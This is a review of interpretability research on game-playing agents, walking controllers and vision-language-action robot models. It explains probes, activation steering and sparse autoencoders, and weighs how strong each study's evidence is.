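|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |

Each edit did the most damage where the researchers intended, and the saw edit did no measurable damage elsewhere. Enemies changing direction may partly explain the rise in failures from enemies moving right. After the saw edit, the network could still detect saws to some extent, because it hit them less often than the original network did when the researchers made saws invisible in the game (32.2% of levels). The network must therefore have other ways of detecting saws, and the researchers never managed to remove more than about half of its ability to detect them without harming the rest of its play.

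Researchers studying one game-playing network could read only one of its five image-processing layers well, and they attribute even that to training it on a great many different game levels. In a separate test, two researchers judged that, on average, about 20% of features made sense in networks trained on 100 levels and about 84% in networks trained on 100,000, though these judgements were subjective. The team suggests that varied training produces readable features because a network that sees only a few levels can memorise them instead of recognising objects, but they call this idea "highly unproven".

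Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese. The network interested them because it sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been in training. Halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that were active at the cheese's location.

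The researchers then changed one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze as if the cheese were there. This method worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner and could not steer the mouse everywhere.

Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The team concluded that they had missed other ways the network finds cheese. Copying the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the mouse's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of mazes. Copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed that move in 11% of mazes, so the channels carry information besides the cheese's position.

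In both studies, researchers found one way that a network tracks an object, then learned from their own tests that it had others. An incomplete account can still help people steer a network, but it is less reliable for predicting what the network won't do, because a network that is "blind" to saws may still dodge them.

### When many strategies work

Sokoban suits this kind of research partly because it is easy to say what a plan should contain: a route to a target for every box. A researcher can then check whether each route works. *ForageWorld*, a survival game on a 96-by-96 grid, has no such standard for a plan. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill, and each time the agent dies it starts again in a new world. Many different strategies can keep an agent alive for a long time, so researchers can't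 tell from its score which one it has learned.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe studying agents in this game with methods from animal research. They had to analyse the agents' behaviour first. By dividing up paths tens of thousands of steps long, they found that an agent first explores in loops, leaving its starting point in a new direction each time and then returning. Later it travels mostly between patches it already knows. Foraging insects do something similar. The reward did not specify these loops, and the researchers hadn't expected them.

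They then asked why the agent returns to one patch and not another, and found that no single factor explained the choice. Among other things, the agent preferred patches that it had visited recently and patches where it had found more food. Separately trained agents also differed, since only some preferred patches where they were less certain of their own position. By contrast, the Sokoban researchers found similar path channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different starting weights.

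A probe of the network's internal activity could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues see this as a strong sign of planning. It is weaker evidence than the Sokoban studies provide, because the post describes no experiment that changes the predicted position and checks whether the agent goes somewhere else. An agent that walks steadily towards a remembered patch would also have a predictable future position, even if it chose each step without planning ahead. The researchers note that the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Settling the question as the Sokoban teams did would mean knowing how a plan is represented in this network, which is harder to guess because many strategies can work.

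### Explained networks and networks in games

Size alone doesn't explain why studios know so little about their networks. The Sokoban network has about 270 times as many weights as one of the Supreme Commander 2 networks. The CoinRun network has roughly 360,000 weights, going by its list of layers, and the maze network has 3.5 million. If researchers can find a planning method in a network with a million weights, they should be able to understand a Supreme Commander 2 network, which is far smaller and has labelled inputs.

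These numbers may make game-playing networks look easier to explain than they are, because researchers chose or built the networks partly for being convenient to study. In the Sokoban and maze networks, each activation in a channel corresponds to a place on a map, so a person can easily see what the channel is tracking. Hilton and colleagues redesigned their network, mainly by using 5 image-processing layers instead of 12, which gathered the readable features into one layer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze study, used a similarly reduced network for a game about keys and doors, and says that the most important next step is to repeat such findings in other games and other kinds of network. Researchers could not match activations to places on the screen in the same way for a network like the one in Gran Turismo Sophy, which receives numbers instead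 of pictures.

Labour is a bigger obstacle. The three Sokoban papers have 11 authors between them, and the first and third appeared about a year apart. The researchers inspected every channel by hand and left 21 unlabelled. Game studios often have to retrain a network when they change the game, so a studio that spent a year explaining one network would probably replace it before finishing.

An explanation of one version of a network may not carry over to the next. Taufeeque and colleagues labeled the channels in their four additional networks with an automatic method instead of inspecting them all again. When they tested the method against their own labels for the original network, it scored 73.7% at finding the box and player channels, on a measure that counts both missed channels and false finds. The method works only because they already knew what to look for, and all five networks had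 the same design and played the same game. A studio that changed its network's inputs or gave it a new task would first have to check whether the old labels still applied.

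## What has been found inside networks that make robots walk and move?

Unlike the Sokoban network, a walking controller has no activations that line up with squares on a map. Its inputs are mostly joint angles and speeds, its outputs vary continuously, and much of each stride comes from the body's weight and momentum. Researchers have almost completely explained some walking networks, but those had three to five neurons and controlled a simulated leg. In larger networks, most findings are about what the activations represent. Researchers have less evidence about which activations the movement depends on, and they can't yet say how such a network computes its commands.

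### A stepping rhythm from a few neurons

In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking* (1999), Beer, Chiel and Gallagher studied central pattern generators, which are circuits that produce a rhythm without receiving one. They used artificial evolution to create these circuits, which engineers sometimes copy from animals by hand. A program started with random networks, kept those that moved the simulated body fastest, altered their parameters slightly and repeated the process. Three neurons drove the leg. Some networks also had one or two interneurons, which connected only to other neurons, and performance increased with the number of interneurons.

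Each neuron i in such a network has a state yᵢ, which changes over time:

τᵢ × (rate of change of yᵢ) = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ)

Here σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) is the output of neuron j, a number between 0 and 1, and θⱼ is its bias. The weight wⱼᵢ sets how strongly neuron j affects neuron i, and τᵢ sets how slowly neuron i responds. If all five neurons connect to one another and to themselves, the network has 25 weights, 5 biases and 5 values of τ, or 35 numbers in total.

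The equation contains no clock, so the rhythm has to come from the way the neurons affect one another. A made-up controller with two neurons shows how this can happen. When its leg neuron is on (output 1), the foot pushes against the ground. When it is off (output 0), the foot lifts and swings forward. A second, slow neuron has a state s, which moves halfway towards the leg neuron's last output in each time step. The leg neuron then turns on if this total is above zero, and off otherwise:

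total = 0.6 × (leg neuron's last output) − s + 0.2

Suppose the leg neuron starts on and s starts at zero.

| Time step | s | Total | Leg neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | on |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.05 | on |
| 3 | 0.88 | −0.08 | off |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.24 | off |
| 5 | 0.22 | −0.02 | off |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | on |

The leg neuron's connection to itself keeps it on until s reaches 0.8, then off until s falls below 0.2. The neuron drives s up while it is on, and s falls while it is off, so the foot alternates between three time steps on the ground and three in the air.

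The evolved networks worked on a similar principle. Beer and colleagues explained the mechanism by dividing the networks into "dynamical modules", groups of neurons that change together while the others stay nearly still. Each module could settle into more than one stable state. A change in one module pushed the next out of its state, and this continued around a closed chain, producing the rhythm.

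Networks that walked about equally well could still have very different weights. The researchers explained this by degeneracy, which means that many sets of weights can produce the same activity, and different activity can produce equally good walking. The two-neuron controller also has a twin with different wiring. Let s move towards 1 minus the leg neuron's last output, starting from 1, and change the leg neuron's total to:

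total = 0.6 × (leg neuron's last output) + s − 0.8

The twin steps at exactly the same moments, but its slow neuron excites the leg neuron, while the first controller's slow neuron inhibits it. Holding s at zero permanently keeps the first controller's foot on the ground and the twin's foot in the air. A researcher who had explained one controller and assumed the other worked the same way would predict the opposite result for the other.

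Evolution scored the networks only on how well they walked, so it did not favour one wiring over another that produced equally good walking. Beer and colleagues also had to analyse the mechanics of the simulated body before they could relate the neurons' activity to walking. They saw no compelling reason to expect larger networks to divide neatly into parts with separate functions, so their method may be hard to extend to hundreds of units.

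### Phases in a simulated runner

In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) looked for a similar sequence of stages in a modern controller. They trained a network to run in HalfCheetah, a simulation of a two-dimensional, two-legged body. The network has 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and six outputs, one for the torque at each joint. They recorded 5,000 time steps of running and used a program to place similar body states close together on a two-dimensional map. They then grouped nearby states and chose the number of groups that made the next group easiest to predict from the current one.

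This gave ten groups, called phases. In the basic cycle, the body comes down from the air, lands on its front leg, pulls its rear leg in, leans back and takes off again. The cycle branches at take-off, in phase 5. Of the 546 time steps in this phase, 276 led straight back to the start and 244 led to four extra phases, in which the body leans further back and lands and jumps again before the cycle restarts.

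The researchers then fitted a simpler model to the network's commands in each phase, which calculates each torque as a sum of separate curves, one for each input. The model's R² scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.90, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The body's pitching speed had more influence on the fitted torques before the longer route than before the shorter one. Yasui and colleagues conclude that the network switches between routes according to this speed.

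The paper also concludes that the network "internally acquires" the phases, but it examines only body states and commands, not the network's activations. The phases might correspond to distinct patterns in the hidden units, or they might exist only in the movement, as with a bouncing ball, which falls, touches the ground and rises in a fixed order without any controller. The network has no memory, so its commands can depend on the stage of the stride only through the current state of the body. The switching rule is a reasonable hypothesis about behaviour. One could test it by changing the pitching speed during phase 5 and checking which route the runner takes, but the paper reports no such test.

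The number of phases also depends on the method. A follow-up paper, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui and colleagues, 2026), reports that the first method failed to find consistent phases in two other simulated bodies, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. One reason is that the next group is also easy to predict if the groups are so broad that most steps stay in the same one. The new method counts only moves between groups, and it groups steps by the current and next states and commands, not just the current state. On average, it found about 10 phases in Ant and about 12 in Walker2D, while the old method found 6 in each. These phases are useful for describing how the bodies move, but the new method still uses nothing from inside the network.

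### Which senses does a walking robot need?

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a saliency method to rank the sensor readings of a simulated four-legged robot by how much its walking network depended on them. They then trained new controllers with only the top-ranked readings: the joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the speed and rotation of the body. These controllers performed about as well as ones with more inputs.

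Retraining is a better test than the ranking alone for an engineer choosing sensors, because it shows directly that a robot can manage without the other sensors. It reveals less about the original network, since a network that never had a certain sensor may learn to walk differently. A list of useful inputs also doesn't show how the network combines them into a step.

### Stairs that a robot can't see

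Some robots have to infer facts that their sensors don't measure. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid and for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to climb stairs without cameras or any other view of the ground. Each controller receives joint readings, the body's rotation and the direction of gravity, and has a memory of 256 units. Different ground can produce the same reading at a given instant, so the controller has to use what happened over the last few steps.

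During training, a second output predicted the robot's next state and a grid of ground heights around it. Training used the errors in these predictions to adjust the network's shared layers, which made the layers more likely to keep information about the terrain. Engineers removed this output before the robot walked, so the controller never received the estimated heights as an input.

Pan and colleagues then used linear probes to measure how much of this information reached the later layers. They trained one set of probes to predict the simulator's true values and another to predict the second output's estimates of them. The table gives R² scores for the humanoid's last hidden layer, just before the joint commands.

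| Quantity | Probe for the true value | Probe for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ground heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope of the ground | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Speed of the body | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Speeds of the joints | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Suppose the true heights at three points are 0, 10 and 20 cm, and a probe predicts 5, 10 and 15. Its squared errors add up to 50, against 200 for always guessing the average, so R² is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. A score of 0.54 therefore means that the layer contains rough information about the ground. The 0.92 is easier to misread because it means that the layer closely matches the estimate made during the analysis, which can be wrong.

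The slope estimate was wrong for about a second on the simulated stairs. When the humanoid's foot first struck a step, the estimate was about 10 degrees and the true slope about 17. Less than half a second later, the estimate had risen above 28 degrees, and it moved back towards the true value once the robot had a foot on the first step. If a builder saw the robot lift its leg too high at this moment, the overestimated slope would be a plausible explanation to test.

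The probe for the direction of gravity scored 0.69 on the humanoid and 0.85 on the Go1. Gravity is one of the controller's inputs, so these scores measure how much of a sensor reading a linear probe can still recover at the last hidden layer, whereas the terrain scores concern something the robot had to infer. The probe for the estimated ground heights scored 0.72 on the Go1, lower than on the humanoid. Pan and colleagues suggest that the Go1 stores evidence about the terrain more in terms of its own tilt. That may be right, but the difference need not come from the robots' shapes, because Beer's evolved networks differed inside even though they moved the same body.

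As with the made-up Pong controller, the probes show what the last layers represent but not whether the controller uses it. Controllers trained without the second output made less progress on difficult terrain, so keeping this information during training evidently helps. But the researchers did not change the terrain information inside a finished controller to see whether the robot lifted its foot. They also ran the probes only in simulation, where the true ground heights are available. The evidence from the physical robots consists of recordings of the humanoid on six steps and the Go1 on three.

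### A rat with no hidden neurons

The strongest evidence about what a movement controller uses comes from a simulated rat. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) modeled the rat's body on measurements of laboratory rats. The body is moved by 38 control signals, some of which bend several joints of the spine, neck or tail at once. They trained one network to control the body in four tasks: jumping over gaps, searching a maze, climbing out of a bowl, and tapping a ball twice with a pause of 800 ± 100 milliseconds. The network received no task label, so it had to infer the task from a small camera image.

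The researchers modelled their paper's question, "Can a neuroscientist understand a virtual rodent?", on Jonas and Kording's study of the Atari chip. They were more hopeful than Jonas and Kording because neuroscientists had developed their methods for systems that sense and move, which a games chip does not. The researchers could also record every unit, sensor reading and movement, which nobody can do in a living rat.

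The network has two main parts. The "core" combines sight with information from the body and feeds the "policy" layers, which produce the movements. Merel and colleagues sorted the rat's behaviour into 50 kinds and measured how similar the activations were for every pair. A layer carries information about the difference between running and rearing if those two produce different activations while two kinds of running produce similar ones. They found that core activity changed over one to ten seconds and differed between tasks. Activity in the policy layers changed within a second, followed fast movements, and was more alike when the rat made the same movement in different tasks. Even the layers nearest the output did not strongly represent the forces at the joints.

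They then interfered with two versions of the network, trained from different starting weights, while each was running. In one version, the rat reached the ball with a spinning jump. Holding 64 units of the final policy layer at their average values disrupted the jump. Keeping units in the core at constant values left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed its target. The researchers also replaced the state of a layer with a recording of its average activity during a spin. This sometimes made the rat spin during the tapping task, depending on its posture at the time, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the output.

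These experiments show more than what the layers represent, because changing the activations changed the movement roughly as expected. Disturbing the core and disturbing the policy layers had different effects, so it is unlikely that disturbing any part of the network would have spoiled the jump. But this contrast is weaker evidence than it looks that the researchers discovered a division of labour, because they had trained the core to estimate future reward and the policy layers to act, and a layer next to the output is bound to affect movement more directly. Merel and colleagues treat the known structure as an advantage, since it let them check that the methods of neuroscience could recover it.

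The steps of the computation remain unexplained. During the double tap, for example, the units peaked one after another, with the peaks spread evenly over the pause. This resembles the closed chain in Beer's networks. The sequence may measure the 800 milliseconds, or it may be a by-product of a body going through a fixed series of movements. Delaying one part of the sequence and checking whether the second tap came late would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper describes no such experiment.

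Later work used a virtual rodent to study real brains, and its results concern what the network and the brains have in common more than how the network computes a movement. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues reported that a virtual rodent predicted the structure of activity in the brains of rats. Their 2025 *Author Correction* disclosed a software fault that had wrongly excluded many of the recorded neurons. Fixing it raised the number of neurons included from 1,249 to 2,654 in one brain region and from 843 to 1,177 in another, without changing the conclusions.

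### Loops in the activity of a simulated fly

*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of research much cheaper with software that trains networks to reproduce recorded animal movements on a single graphics processor. The researchers have so far applied it to a rat, a fruit fly, a stick insect, a worm and the arm of a mouse. In each network, one part compresses the next few target poses into a short list of numbers, which the researchers call the "motor intention". A second part combines this list with sensor readings to produce the command.

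Researchers analyzed the fly and mouse-arm controllers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary the most. In the fly, one direction followed walking speed, and activity along two others traced a loop once per leg cycle. In the mouse arm, three directions accounted for 79.9% of the variation in the motor intention, but only 54.6% in the early layers after it and 66.2% in the last. Three-dimensional plots of those later layers therefore omit at least a third of the variation.

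The second part of the network gets information about the target movement only from the motor intention, so it must use the motor intention to copy the animal. This doesn't show that the fly's speed depends on the direction the researchers found. If it does, pushing the motor intention along that direction should make the fly walk faster. Zhang and colleagues do not report trying this, and they say their examples are not a complete account of how the controllers represent movement.

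In one experiment with the rat, the training data limited how fast the network could make it run. The researchers froze the part that produces commands and trained a new network to supply it with motor intentions, rewarding the new network when the rat ran at a set speed. The rat never ran faster than about 0.6 metres per second, which was near the top of the range in the recordings. A network trained from scratch reached 2 metres per second, but with a jittery gait unlike that of real rats.

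None of these experiments changed an activation inside a physical robot while it walked. Such an experiment is possible, because a robot's own computer calculates every activation and could record or alter it. But the effect of a change is easier to measure in a simulator, which can return the body to exactly the same position and run the next second twice, once with the change and once without. A real robot's steps always vary slightly, and an experiment that goes wrong may break it.

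## What has been found inside models that turn images and instructions into robot actions?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in camera images and a written instruction such as "put the banana in the blender", and outputs movements for a robot's arm and gripper. Researchers have found activations inside VLAs that correspond to how high the gripper lifts, which stage a task has reached and which object the robot will pick up. They have changed what real robot arms do by changing such activations, and in some experiments this worked on every trial. But none of these studies traces the steps from picture to movement the way the Sokoban researchers traced much of how their network plans a push.

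### The parts of a VLA

Designers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The network cuts each camera image into patches and represents each patch and each word of the instruction as a list of numbers called a token. A stack of layers passes information between the tokens, and each layer adds its results to the lists it received. Researchers do most of their reading and editing on these running totals, which they call the residual stream.

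OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, outputs movements the way a chatbot outputs words, one token at a time. Each action token stands for a small range of values. If a designer splits the range from −1 to 1 into 200 tokens, each token covers 0.01, and the model can't control the robot more finely than that. *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) gives this limit on smooth control as one reason designers have turned to another method.

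π0.5, a model with about 3 billion weights from the company Physical Intelligence, uses that other method, which is called flow matching. It has a second network, the action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps. At each step the expert calculates how fast every number should change. Suppose the number for moving the gripper sideways starts at −0.8, and the expert gives a rate of 1.2 in each of ten steps that last 0.1. The number rises by 0.12 per step and ends at 0.4. A real expert recalculates the rate each time, and π0.5's does this for 50 positions in the coming movement at once. While it works, it draws on the activations of the vision-language model.

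Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, or DROID, a standard robot arm setup with a large collection of recordings from real rooms.

### Why tools for text models can mislead

For large networks, researchers developed probes, steering and sparse autoencoders mainly on models that write text. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, warns that these tools rely on seven convenient properties of text models, and that a VLA lacks two to six of them, depending on its design.

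A text model has one residual stream, layers that all have the same structure, and a single table that converts activations into words. Researchers can apply that table halfway through the network to see which word the model ranks highest at that point. The model produces each word in one pass, and researchers can compare that word with a correct answer. π0.5 has two connected networks. One of them, the action expert, produces numbers instead of words and runs several times for each movement. Researchers also have no single correct movement to compare with its output, because a robot can pick up a cup in many ways.

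The guide's main concern is that the tools still produce plausible numbers, but the numbers no longer mean what they did for a text model. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report a clear example in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from π0.5's action expert, averaged over the 50 positions in a movement, and then replaced the expert's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The reconstruction was excellent by the usual measure, with an R² above 0.95, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the average no longer distinguished approaching an object from gripping it. Reconstructing each position separately kept the success rate at around 81%.

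Attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates what activation patching would show without making every copy, has a similar problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared these estimates with the results of actual activation patching. The estimates matched closely for a model called GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, especially in the early layers, so researchers can't assume that a method tested on one VLA will work on another.

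### Making an arm move lower or slower

Many units in VLAs add a fixed pattern to the residual stream when they are active. Häon and colleagues listed the words in the model's vocabulary that each pattern favoured. One unit in the vision-language model underlying π0, a predecessor of π0.5, favoured "mouse" and "keyboard". Most of these associations remained after training on robot data, although a VLA never outputs a word. Fewer than 25% of the units had switched to predicting actions, and those units appeared in every layer, so the layers were not clearly divided into some for the task and others for the movement.

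The researchers then chose 10 or 20 units whose words related to speed and held their activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA did ten simulated tasks. The gripper moved about 28% further on average with "fast" units than with "slow" ones. Depending on the setting, the effect ranged from almost nothing (and slightly in the wrong direction) to 1.4 standard deviations. The comparison is between two interventions, so it doesn't measure how far either one moved the robot from its normal behaviour.

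For the test on a real UR5 arm, the team trained a version of the model called π0-FAST on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at different heights, with instructions that didn't mention height. Over ten runs, raising the "low" units produced the lowest paths of any condition, while raising the "high" units changed little. Adding "low" to the instruction had less effect than changing the units, and changing randomly chosen units had hardly any effect.

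In the speed experiment, the researchers calculated the steered commands during each run, but the arm carried out only the unsteered ones. The "slow" units made the steered commands smaller, so they evidently affect speed, but one can't tell whether the arm would still have delivered its toy seal to the plate if it had followed those commands.

### Choosing how to grasp

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer and colleagues, provides stronger evidence from real arms. The team first fitted linear probes to four VLAs. The probes predicted the gripper's position well, with R² scores from 0.81 to 1.00, but were less accurate for the movement the model was about to command. Some of the models receive the arm's position as an input, just as the stair-climbing robots received the direction of gravity. OpenVLA receives only a single picture and the instruction,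 so it must have computed the position from them.

The probes also supply the steering. Häon's team held units at the same value throughout, whereas Buurmeijer and colleagues calculate at every pass the smallest change that brings the probe's reading within a chosen limit:

change = (limit − reading) × W / ‖W‖²

W is the probe's list of weights and ‖W‖² is the sum of their squares. Suppose a probe with weights 3 and 4 reads a lift of 0.15 metres, and the limit is 0.10. The change is −0.05 × (3, 4) / 25, or −0.006 for one activation and −0.008 for the other, which lowers the reading by 0.018 + 0.032 = 0.05 metres. If the reading is already within the limit, the method changes nothing. The method guarantees that the probe's reading stays within the limit, but it doesn't guarantee how the arm moves.

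The researchers tried the method on π0.5 and compared it with rewording the instruction and with Häon's method. The percentages give how often the robot made the preferred choice.

| Preferred choice | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Häon's method | Probe steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine bottle by its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Coffee mug by its handle (real arm) | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
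| Banana and not a metal fork, for a blender (real arm) | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl and not a plastic one, for an oven (real arm) | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These effects are large and hold outside simulation, but they are less reliable than a safety engineer would want. The robot still gripped about a quarter of the mugs by the rim, which put a finger in the coffee. Each 100% result comes from 50 runs, and a method that failed 5% of the time would complete 50 runs without a failure about 8% of the time. In the blender and oven tests, the robot only had to pick the object up. The team also fitted its probes to runs of the unmodified robot on these same tasks, and in every task that robot already made the preferred choice some of the time. The results therefore give no evidence that steering could produce a grip the robot had never learned.

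Engineers don't always need steering. Directly clipping the robot's commands also worked well for limiting how high it lifted an object, though the lower limit needed a safety margin. Steering is more attractive for a preference like "by the handle", which is hard to write as a numerical limit.

### General features and memorised episodes

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, used sparse autoencoders, so they didn't have to guess which words to look for, as Häon's team did, or label runs, as Buurmeijer's did. They examined 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA by hand and could connect 95 of them to something visible, such as a grasp or a particular scene.

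One feature was active whenever the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When the researchers added this feature's pattern to the activations in simulation, the robot went to the object and hovered over it without picking it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried something to its destination. When they added that one, the robot skipped the object and went straight to the destination, and in one task it pushed the basket out of the way. The researchers had interpreted each feature before steering with it, and the robot did roughly what the interpretation predicted. But they showed this on three tasks per feature and gave no success rates. They also found many features with equally clear meanings but little or no predictable effect.

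Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event in many episodes, and memorised if it belongs to one episode or scene. They labelled 30 features for each dataset by hand and fitted a formula to the labels. For LIBERO it is:

score = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × strength − 0.36 × duration

Onsets are how many times the feature switches on in an episode where it appears, and coverage is the share of episodes where it appears. Strength is its average peak, and duration is how long it stays on, as a share of the episode. For example, a feature scores 1.86 if it has a strength of 1, appears in every episode, switches on twice and stays on for a tenth of the episode each time. A standard curve converts that score into an 87% probability of being general. A feature of the same strength scores −2.08, or 11%, if it appears in 2% of episodes,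 switches on once and stays on for nine-tenths of the episode.

| Model and training data | Features | General | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal (10 tasks) | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO (40 tasks) | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 different instructions in the sample) | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |

The share of general features rises with the variety of the training data, from 0.4% to 10.8%. This fits the CoinRun study, where training on more levels also gave more features that made sense to people. The exact shares are less reliable. The formula behind the DROID figures uses different numbers, fitted to different labels, which may account for some of the gap. A feature for a rare but widely useful grip would count as memorised because it seldom appears. And a feature that is active only in one kitchen may represent that kitchen rather than replay a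 movement recorded there. Swann and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between datasets than on the percentages.

The researchers also checked whether longer training makes features less general. The median probability that a feature was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 training steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 with knowledge insulation, a technique that protects the vision-language model from damage while the action expert learns. These differences are tiny, and the researchers treat them as only weak evidence.

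Researchers have learned less from switching features off than from adding them. In *Editing the Goal* (2026), researchers switched off 40 features of π0.5 one at a time, most of them chosen for their link to the word that names the robot's goal. In 39 cases the robot still succeeded at least 80% of the time. Grant and colleagues found no effect from single features in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried, and suggest that VLAs spread each concept over several features. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reverses the order used by Swann's team, first identifying events in recorded runs and then looking for features that match them. Suppressing those features made OpenVLA and π0.5 fail more often, though some of that damage may not be specific to the events.

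### Does the robot follow the picture or the instruction?

In an early version of their study, with over 25,000 runs on three models, Grant and colleagues concluded that vision "completely dominates" language. They later expanded the study to more than 420,000 runs on five vision-language-action models (VLAs) and one small model without language. The expanded version concludes more cautiously that four of the five VLAs give the instruction less weight than the picture when the picture alone shows what to do.

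The simplest evidence comes from leaving the instruction empty. The scene gives strong clues to the task in LIBERO-Object but not in LIBERO-Goal.

| Model | Object, correct instruction | Object, empty | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

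OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous movements, does almost as well without the instruction in LIBERO-Object, while π0.5 loses most of its success without one. The success rate of a fifth model, SmolVLA, dropped from 89% to zero. So "vision dominates" describes only some models on some tasks. If the scene nearly always shows what the task is, imitation training does little to make a network use the instruction, because the words hardly improve its predictions.

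A model may also use an instruction without understanding it. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. Yet probes could distinguish kinds of instruction in every VLA's late layers with over 99% accuracy. As in the made-up Pong controller, information that a probe can read may have little effect on the action.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues is harder to interpret. They recorded the action expert's activations while π0.5 did one task, then used them to replace the action expert's activations while the model faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot followed the path of the recorded task. They repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm. With activations from a block-stacking task, the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. With activations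 from the soft-toy task and an instruction to stack blocks, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 runs, even if the gripper closed on nothing.

The researchers conclude that the model stores a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace. But they had overwritten the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's expert, and little happens after those layers except the conversion into commands. The experiment therefore comes close to replaying the recorded movement, which will miss an object that has moved. On the real arm, they also started the expert from the same random numbers as in the recorded run, which makes the replay even closer to the original. Without the injected activations, the arm went to the object in its new place. So on that task, π0.5 was using its cameras to find the object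 and had turned "the toy" into a position by the last layers.

The figures for other models depend on the method of measurement. X-VLA's rate was 99.8%, but only after the researchers excluded the 60% of time steps at which the movement resembled both tasks about equally. GR00T's rate was 57% when they compared commands and under 7% when they compared the gripper's velocity.

Researchers can learn more by changing the vision-language part, because the action expert still has to produce the movement. In one matched test, π0.5 completed 6% of the LIBERO-Goal tasks when given an empty instruction. When Grant and colleagues copied in the vision-language part's activations from runs with the correct instruction, it completed 80%. In four of the five VLAs, they could restore the goal by editing only the positions where the instruction would be, and edits from the wrong task did not restore it.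 This is good evidence that the vision-language part supplies the goal.

*Editing the Goal* narrows this to a single word. The researchers replaced the features at the word naming the goal with those of another goal. At the first layer, the best version of this edit made π0.5 do the other task in 20 of 20 runs, though an edit so close to the input is much like changing the word itself. The edit worked only partly at layer 5 and not at all at layer 11, perhaps because the information had by then spread to other tokens. The unedited robot also did the second task in at least 19 of 20 runs when given the second instruction, so π0.5 follows its instructions well in these scenes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, which compared π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, likewise found that how much the words matter, and where in the network, differs from model to model.

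### Could a builder find a fault this way?

All four main studies began with a behaviour that the researchers had chosen or already seen. Grant and colleagues, for example, set out to explain why a robot that can put a can of soup in a basket drops it on the floor after someone moves the basket five centimetres. A builder who suspects this fault can check for it more quickly by moving the basket than by recording activations, but learning that basket position is worth testing is harder.

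Swann's measures might help with that, because they need only the model and its training data, not robot runs. A builder who found almost no general features would have a reason to collect more varied recordings. But nobody has yet shown that the share of general features predicts how often a robot will fail, and the small changes during training suggest that the measure would detect only large differences. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) proposes a more specific check, which estimates how much each region of the image influences the action and how much of that influence comes from things irrelevant to the task. If the check showed that a robot's grasp of a cup depended on a poster behind the cup, the builder could take the poster down and test again.

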